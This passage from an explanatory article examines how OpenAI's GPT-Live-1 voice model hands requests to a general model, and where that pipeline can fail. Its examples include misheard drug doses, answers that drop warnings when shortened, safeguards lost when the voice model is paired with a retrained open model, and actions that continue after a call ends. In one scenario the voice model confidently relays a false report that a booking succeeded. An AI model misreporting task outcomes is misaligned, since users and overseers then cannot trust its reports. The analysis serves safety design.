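| Leaves out how the user sounded | No | The audio and the text of the request |
| Distorts the answer | No | The general model's answer and the spoken reply |

Conversations about loneliness or distress rarely need a search, so the voice model probably handles most of them without help. GPT-Live-1 also scored lowest on emotional reliance and mental health in the table above. In these conversations, users depend on the voice model's own safety training and on the monitors that follow the call.

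The voice model can mishear a request. If it mistakes "Newark" for "New York", the general model would search for the wrong city and return a correct timetable for it, and its safety training would not catch the mistake. A mistake about medicine could do more harm. If a parent asks about a 15-milligram dose and the voice model passes on "50", the general model might warn that this is too much for a child, which would at least expose the error. If the voice model confused two drugs with similar names and similar doses, the dose would not reveal the error.

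A request can also be accurate but incomplete, because OpenAI's sample code passes only text to the general model. If a child asks about medication, the general model may answer as if to an adult if the text leaves out how young the caller sounds.

The voice model can distort the general model's answer by shortening it. Suppose the general model replies that a child can have another dose of paracetamol after six hours, unless a cold remedy she took earlier also contained some. Speech encourages short answers, so the voice model might say only, "Yes, after six hours," and leave out the warning about the cold remedy. OpenAI's monitors check for unsafe content, but this sentence would resemble ordinary advice.

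OpenAI could measure these errors by putting the same question to the general model in writing and to the complete system in speech, then comparing the answers. Repeating the test with noise, and with one model replaced at a time, would show which model caused a difference. *Omni-Decision* separated planning from perception in much the same way. OpenAI's published benchmark results for developers already depend on which general model is paired with GPT-Live-1. It ranked first on Tau3, a test of spoken customer service, when paired with GPT-6 Astra, but its scores for hesitant and self-corrected requests came from pairing it with Terra. A developer who chooses a third model can't assume that either result applies.

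The inherited safeguards are also less certain in the developer version. If a developer connects GPT-Live-1 to another company's model, delegated work inherits that model's safeguards. These could be as strict as OpenAI's, or nearly absent if someone has retrained an open model never to refuse. The July system card's claim about inheritance covers only OpenAI's own flagship models.

### When speech becomes an action

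*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a November survey, introduces the term *commitment boundary* for the point where a system stops treating its interpretation of speech as provisional and turns it into a stored fact, a plan or a request that software can carry out. Mistakes can be harder to correct after that point. For example, a wrong train ticket is harder to correct than wrong information about a train.

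Suppose the user had said, "Book the last train to Newark on Friday. Actually, make that Saturday." A system that delegates after "Friday" can begin to look for trains, which does no harm if the user changes the day, but buying the ticket then would be a mistake. A pause shows only that the user may have finished speaking, so the survey separates the end of an utterance from the decision to act on it.

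Speed and accuracy can conflict here. On one test of tool calls cited in the survey, DuplexSLA, a system that plans actions while it listens and speaks, scored 85.6% with a delay of 0.65 seconds. A cascade scored 91.3% but took 2.77 seconds. Many users would prefer the faster system for a weather report, but for a purchase the higher accuracy is worth an extra two seconds.

When an action in a connected app needs approval, ChatGPT Voice asks the user to review it on screen and tap a button. It doesn't accept a spoken "yes". If the screen shows the details, the user can check "New York" or "Friday" before anything happens. Requiring a tap also prevents a voice on television from approving a payment. OpenAI says that GPT-Live can respond when people are talking to each other, so accepting approval by voice would be risky in a shared room.

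The approval screen is inconvenient for people who use voice because their hands or eyes are busy. ChatGPT also works in cars, where a driver shouldn't be reading a screen. By default, ChatGPT can take actions in connected apps without approval if OpenAI classes them as low-risk. It would probably carry out a misheard request to search a mailbox without asking first.

*Voice Agents* also distinguishes between stopping speech and cancelling an action. If the user says "stop", GPT-Live can stop talking immediately, but the general model may still be working. In ChatGPT Work, an unfinished task can continue in text after the user ends the call. This is useful for a long report, but someone who hangs up to stop a mistaken booking needs to check that the task has stopped as well.

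Even an approved action can fail. The general model may send the booking form, but the railway's website may reject it or issue a ticket for the wrong train. The survey uses *agency closure* to mean carrying out an authorised action, checking the result, repairing any mistake and telling the user what happened. OpenAI similarly warns users of ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for its always-on agents, that approving an order doesn't confirm it, so they should look for the merchant's confirmation.

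With GPT-Live, the voice model tells the user about the booking by repeating what the general model reported. If the general model wrongly reports that the purchase succeeded, the voice model will probably repeat this as confidently as it would a true report. The survey points out that a component's report of its own success is not independent evidence. The system could get better evidence by retrieving the booking from the railway's website and comparing the station and date with what the user asked for, including the correction.
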